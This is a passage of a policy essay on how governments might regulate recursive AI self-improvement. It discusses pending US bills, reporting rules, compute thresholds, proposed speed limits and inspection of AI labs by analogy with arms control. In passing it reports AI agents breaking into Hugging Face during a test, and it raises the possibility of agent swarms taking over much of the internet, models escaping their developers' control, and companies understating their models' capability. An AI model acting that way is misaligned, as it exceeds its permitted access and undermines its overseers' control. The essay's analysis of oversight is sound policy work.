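| July 2028 | 6 | About 1.5 times |
| January 2029 | 0 | Today's pace |

A six-month change in either date could therefore determine whether the rules take effect during a modest acceleration or an explosion. If returns to research effort were below 1, progress would be slowing by January 2029 in every row.

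Much of the disagreement about when to regulate comes from different forecasts of when full automation will happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of full automation in 2027 at slightly above 50%, so he should expect the act to arrive late even if Congress hurried. Erdil's median date is 2040, so he should expect the act to arrive more than a decade early.

Congress will probably act slowly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, which they later split into separate bills so that different committees could consider them. Eleven of these bills cleared committee in July. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

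The November midterm elections may speed up AI regulation. Democrats, who generally favor AI rules more than Republicans do, won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to pass a law that President Trump opposed. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

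Governments can also act quickly without a new law. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost as soon as the Act passed, so the government could still intervene during the 18 months. However, an emergency order can stop a model that officials know to be dangerous, but it can't set rules for how closely people should supervise a company's research agents.

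### What present law covers

After a dispute over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, state lawmakers shifted from making AI companies liable for harm to making them more transparent (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. In the EU, developers can show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for assessing and reducing severe risks by following a code of practice published in July 2025.

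These laws were mainly a response to models the public can use, and they fit AI research inside companies less well. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, but it does not require them to report how much of their research is done by AI or how fast their models are improving. Chan and colleagues, citing Kwon and Casper's *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (2026) among other work, conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure.

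Incident reports are a poor way to detect acceleration. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws define catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries or damage from a "single incident", and that their definitions of a safety incident generally require actual harm. A company whose research became five times faster might have nothing to report because the faster research had not yet caused any harm.

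Another weakness is SB 53's definition of a frontier model, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, including some at the frontier. Lawmakers chose a number that was easy to measure, but better algorithms soon made it a poor guide to ability. Lowering the threshold would help only until algorithms improved again.

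A newer bill shows that lawmakers can easily overlook research inside companies, even when that research is what alarmed them. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have applied to it.

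### The bills before Congress

As of December 2026, Congress has three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, and none is law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require tests of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Most distinctive feature |
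|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with self-improvement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced models, could require a company to set and keep to limits on the growth of its models' capabilities or on the resources it uses to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test a model before the company used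 it internally as well as before release, which would close the gap in the Kill Switch Act.

Maloy is the bill's only Republican sponsor. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), she stressed clear rules for companies and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The FRONTIER Act had broader support at first, when three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The original version would have stopped states from adding their own rules in several areas. Trahan's revision lets states go further than the federal government, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

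Any of these laws would need people to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar proposal, argues that compulsory testing is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and equipment to keep up with every frontier release. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. This is a point in favour of the SAFE AI Act, although a government agency would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

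Representative Josh Gottheimer agrees that outside testers can't replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. His American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, usually for 30 days and sometimes for 60. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* lists cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons as subjects of the reviews, but not skill at AI research. If the government missed its deadline, a company could generally release the model anyway, so the rule would become weaker as models arrived faster.

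### Acting on poor evidence or acting late

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with controlling any new technology. Early on, a government can easily change the technology's course but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

Some AI rules and proposals have already come too early. The EU wrote its first draft for the wrong kind of AI, and California's compute threshold became outdated. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks the slowdown some people proposed in 2023 would have achieved little. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying the dangers of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very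 well. Researchers would therefore not have known what to do with the extra time.

Self-improvement makes waiting more dangerous than it is with most technologies, because the best evidence that gains are compounding is that progress has already sped up. Measurements of the pace are also imprecise. METR's estimate of a doubling at Anthropic had a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If a regulator could measure no more precisely after full automation, it could barely distinguish a 1.7-fold speedup from no change. In the 17-month calculation, progress takes about eight months to speed up that much. By the time the regulator was confident, it might have nine months left before the tenfold pace, half as long as the SAFE AI Act's main measures would take to start.

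Better measurements would help, and so would early preparation. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare measures now and activate them as evidence comes in. A legislature could pass a law whose strictest parts took effect only if certain signs of acceleration appeared. Until then, regulators could do the slow work of hiring staff, writing the detailed rules and practising using them. If the signs never appeared, the law would have cost relatively little.

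The strength of evidence needed for a regulation also depends on how much harm it would do if it proved unnecessary. If AI progress turns out to be slow, a government can repeal an unnecessary reporting rule, and companies will have lost some staff time. An unnecessary year-long pause would delay useful products and medical research, and ending the pause would not recover the lost time. Evidence that is good enough to justify a reporting rule may therefore be far too weak to justify a pause.

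### Reporting

Reporting is the easiest measure to justify now. Chan and colleagues propose that companies give governments and outside auditors standard figures on three subjects. Some would show whether an explosion is likely, such as how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. Others would show whether one had begun, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI and the rate at which algorithms are improving. The rest would cover supervision, including how a company decides to give its research agents more freedom and what has gone wrong when it has done so.

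Most of these figures would be useful even if no explosion came. Standard definitions, for example, would make Anthropic's automation index comparable with OpenAI's agent-workdays. Chan, Padarath and colleagues earlier proposed tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, and company accountants already record much of the data this requires.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican, would be a first step. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the bill would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems do AI research. It would also let federal evaluators, under testing agreements between the government and companies, ask for internal figures, including estimates of how much work goes ahead without human review. As long as those agreements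 are voluntary, a company with alarming figures might choose to withdraw from them.

Companies will object that such figures reveal commercial secrets, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. They could give the figures to a regulator in confidence, as banks already do with much of their data. Outside researchers still could not check the regulator's conclusions, but the government would know much more than it does today.

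### Thresholds

A threshold rule takes effect only when a model or company reaches a certain level. In principle, this suits the timing problem well, because lawmakers can decide what will happen at that level before they know when it will be reached, but the difficulty is choosing what to measure.

Computing power is a poor trigger for regulation, for the reasons already given. Relying on a company's own judgement is also risky, since METR thinks Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's progress had sped up. A threshold based on one benchmark would tempt companies to do badly on it. Using several indicators from different sources would be safer. For example, regulators could track AI's share of research, measured progress and staff spending, and require stricter supervision if any two passed set levels.

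Some thresholds, as designed, would trigger regulation too late. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk, and the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge. Under the bill, fast research would not justify action until it had produced a model that posed an imminent risk on this scale.

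Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Limits on growth

Limits on growth would control the pace directly. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which might include a 60- to 90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

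Such a wait would set a minimum legal length for each improvement loop. If each loop made models 30% more capable, a 90-day wait would limit growth to about 2.9-fold a year and a 60-day wait to about 4.8-fold, compared with 23-fold if loops shrank to a month. The company could keep working with its older models during the wait, so the rule would be much less severe than a pause.

The same wait would also hold back more progress as research sped up, giving companies a much stronger reason to look for ways around the rule. The obvious way is to call a new model an update. A rule that applied only to newly trained models would also miss gains from post-training and from better tools around a model. Companies might also save up improvements and make larger jumps, which are harder to test.

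The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities would avoid some of these problems, because they would apply however a company improved its model. But they would require a good scale for measuring capabilities, and the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be one, since its points don't necessarily represent equal improvements. A company near its limit would also have good reason to make its models look worse than they are. Limits on inputs, such as the computing power that AI agents may use for research, would be easier to check but would become looser as algorithms improved. Using both kinds of limit would probably work better than using either alone.

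### Why AI is harder to verify than missiles

A limit that rivals accept only if everyone else keeps to it also needs verification. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois safety laws later asked companies to agree to slow down, with independent verification, until safety research caught up, as the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener announced in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

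Arms control is the obvious model for regulating AI. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their launchers for long-range missiles. Each could check much of the other's compliance with satellites, because silos take a long time to build, stay where they are and have no civilian use. The 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles went further and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy its missiles.

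Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the images don't show what its chips are doing. The same chips may be answering customers' questions in the morning and running automated AI researchers in the afternoon. Cheating would also take up only a small part of a large company's capacity. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a company with a million chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month using a tenth of them. An improved algorithm needs no building, and someone can copy a finished model onto a few disks.

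Inspectors would therefore have to examine the research itself. To check whether a company's research has sped up, they may need to learn why, and that knowledge could help a competitor speed up its own. Missile inspectors mostly didn't have this problem, because they could count missiles without learning how to build one.

Frontier AI research has one physical weakness that helps verification. It needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Governments could try to track every large collection of these chips, but the Megaspeed affair suggests that they are not yet good at it. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of the chip maker Nvidia, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. At a Senate hearing in December, Elizabeth Warren questioned the claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that he had counted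 every chip the company shipped there.

The nuclear record is also less reassuring than the missile treaties suggest. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of the nuclear sites it declared, while running a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A secret AI project could be even harder to detect, because it could run in an ordinary data centre among thousands of legitimate jobs, whereas uranium enrichment needs large special-purpose plants.

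Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to that of employees. They could compare a company's promises with what its training systems were doing. Amodei takes the idea partly from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff, and calls it the key step for verifying any agreement on the pace of AI development. It could work well among companies in democratic countries that have agreed to it. China and the United States seem unlikely to give each other's evaluators that much access, so a global agreement would probably have to rely on cruder checks of chips, electricity and data centres. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on such methods now, because the tools needed to verify a pause don't exist yet.

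### Who wants to slow down

Amodei's position has changed quickly. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared politicians to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello, to explain why law lags behind AI. At the time, he wanted compulsory tests for several dangers, including automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). By September he wanted companies to slow down.

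His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a large group of agents could go wrong. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk. His plan is to start with evaluators inside companies, then set common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally try to include authoritarian governments.

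Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and later said it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too, according to the Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Voluntary action has the advantage of speed. Amodei defends it because laws take time and AI is moving quickly, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

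But each company has a strong reason to stop limiting its pace when a competitor gets ahead. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A government could solve both problems by making the limits compulsory for everyone.

The Trump administration has so far preferred to leave the companies in charge. In a June executive order, it asked them to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before wider release, and specified that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. An early, unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump has dismissed calls to slow down as "negative forces".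 Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in September he and the heads of six companies, including Altman, Amodei and Huang, signed a one-page voluntary accord that he described as "self-policing".

The accord is weak, but it does set deadlines. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates are far sooner than any Congress could impose. The accord also leaves open later regulation, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But it includes no penalty. Warren told AP that Huang's conduct showed why company leaders could not be trusted to police themselves. Huang also has an unusually direct interest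 in the pace of AI, because his company sells the chips.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, has argued for a position between self-policing and broad licensing, with narrow rules for the few companies that could cause a catastrophe. In 2025 he and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies that spend heavily on AI research, instead of models above a compute threshold. This would leave small developers alone. It also fits self-improvement well, because the rules would cover a company's unreleased models and internal agents from the beginning.

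Some people think this is too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such AI first and because people would lose its benefits. His own father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Even a moderate slowdown could delay treatment, because if AI found a cure a year later, patients would also get it about a year later, however long the clinical trials took.

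Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Rich companies can follow strict rules more easily than new ones can. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI's support for compulsory testing reflects business interests as well as real concern. Rules could shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market, for example. Anthropic faces the same accusation. These suspicions are reasonable, but a rule that benefits a company can also be good for the public, so lawmakers still have to judge each rule on its merits.

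The risk of abuse by governments is harder to address. Chan and colleagues, who favour preparing limits, warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except its favourite. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected on similar grounds to a provision in the June order that lets officials help choose which partners get early access to new models. The fear is plausible, because the government had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after their dispute over military uses. Published thresholds and review by a judge would make such favouritism harder. They would also slow an emergency order, which is a serious drawback if the emergency is a model that improves every few weeks.
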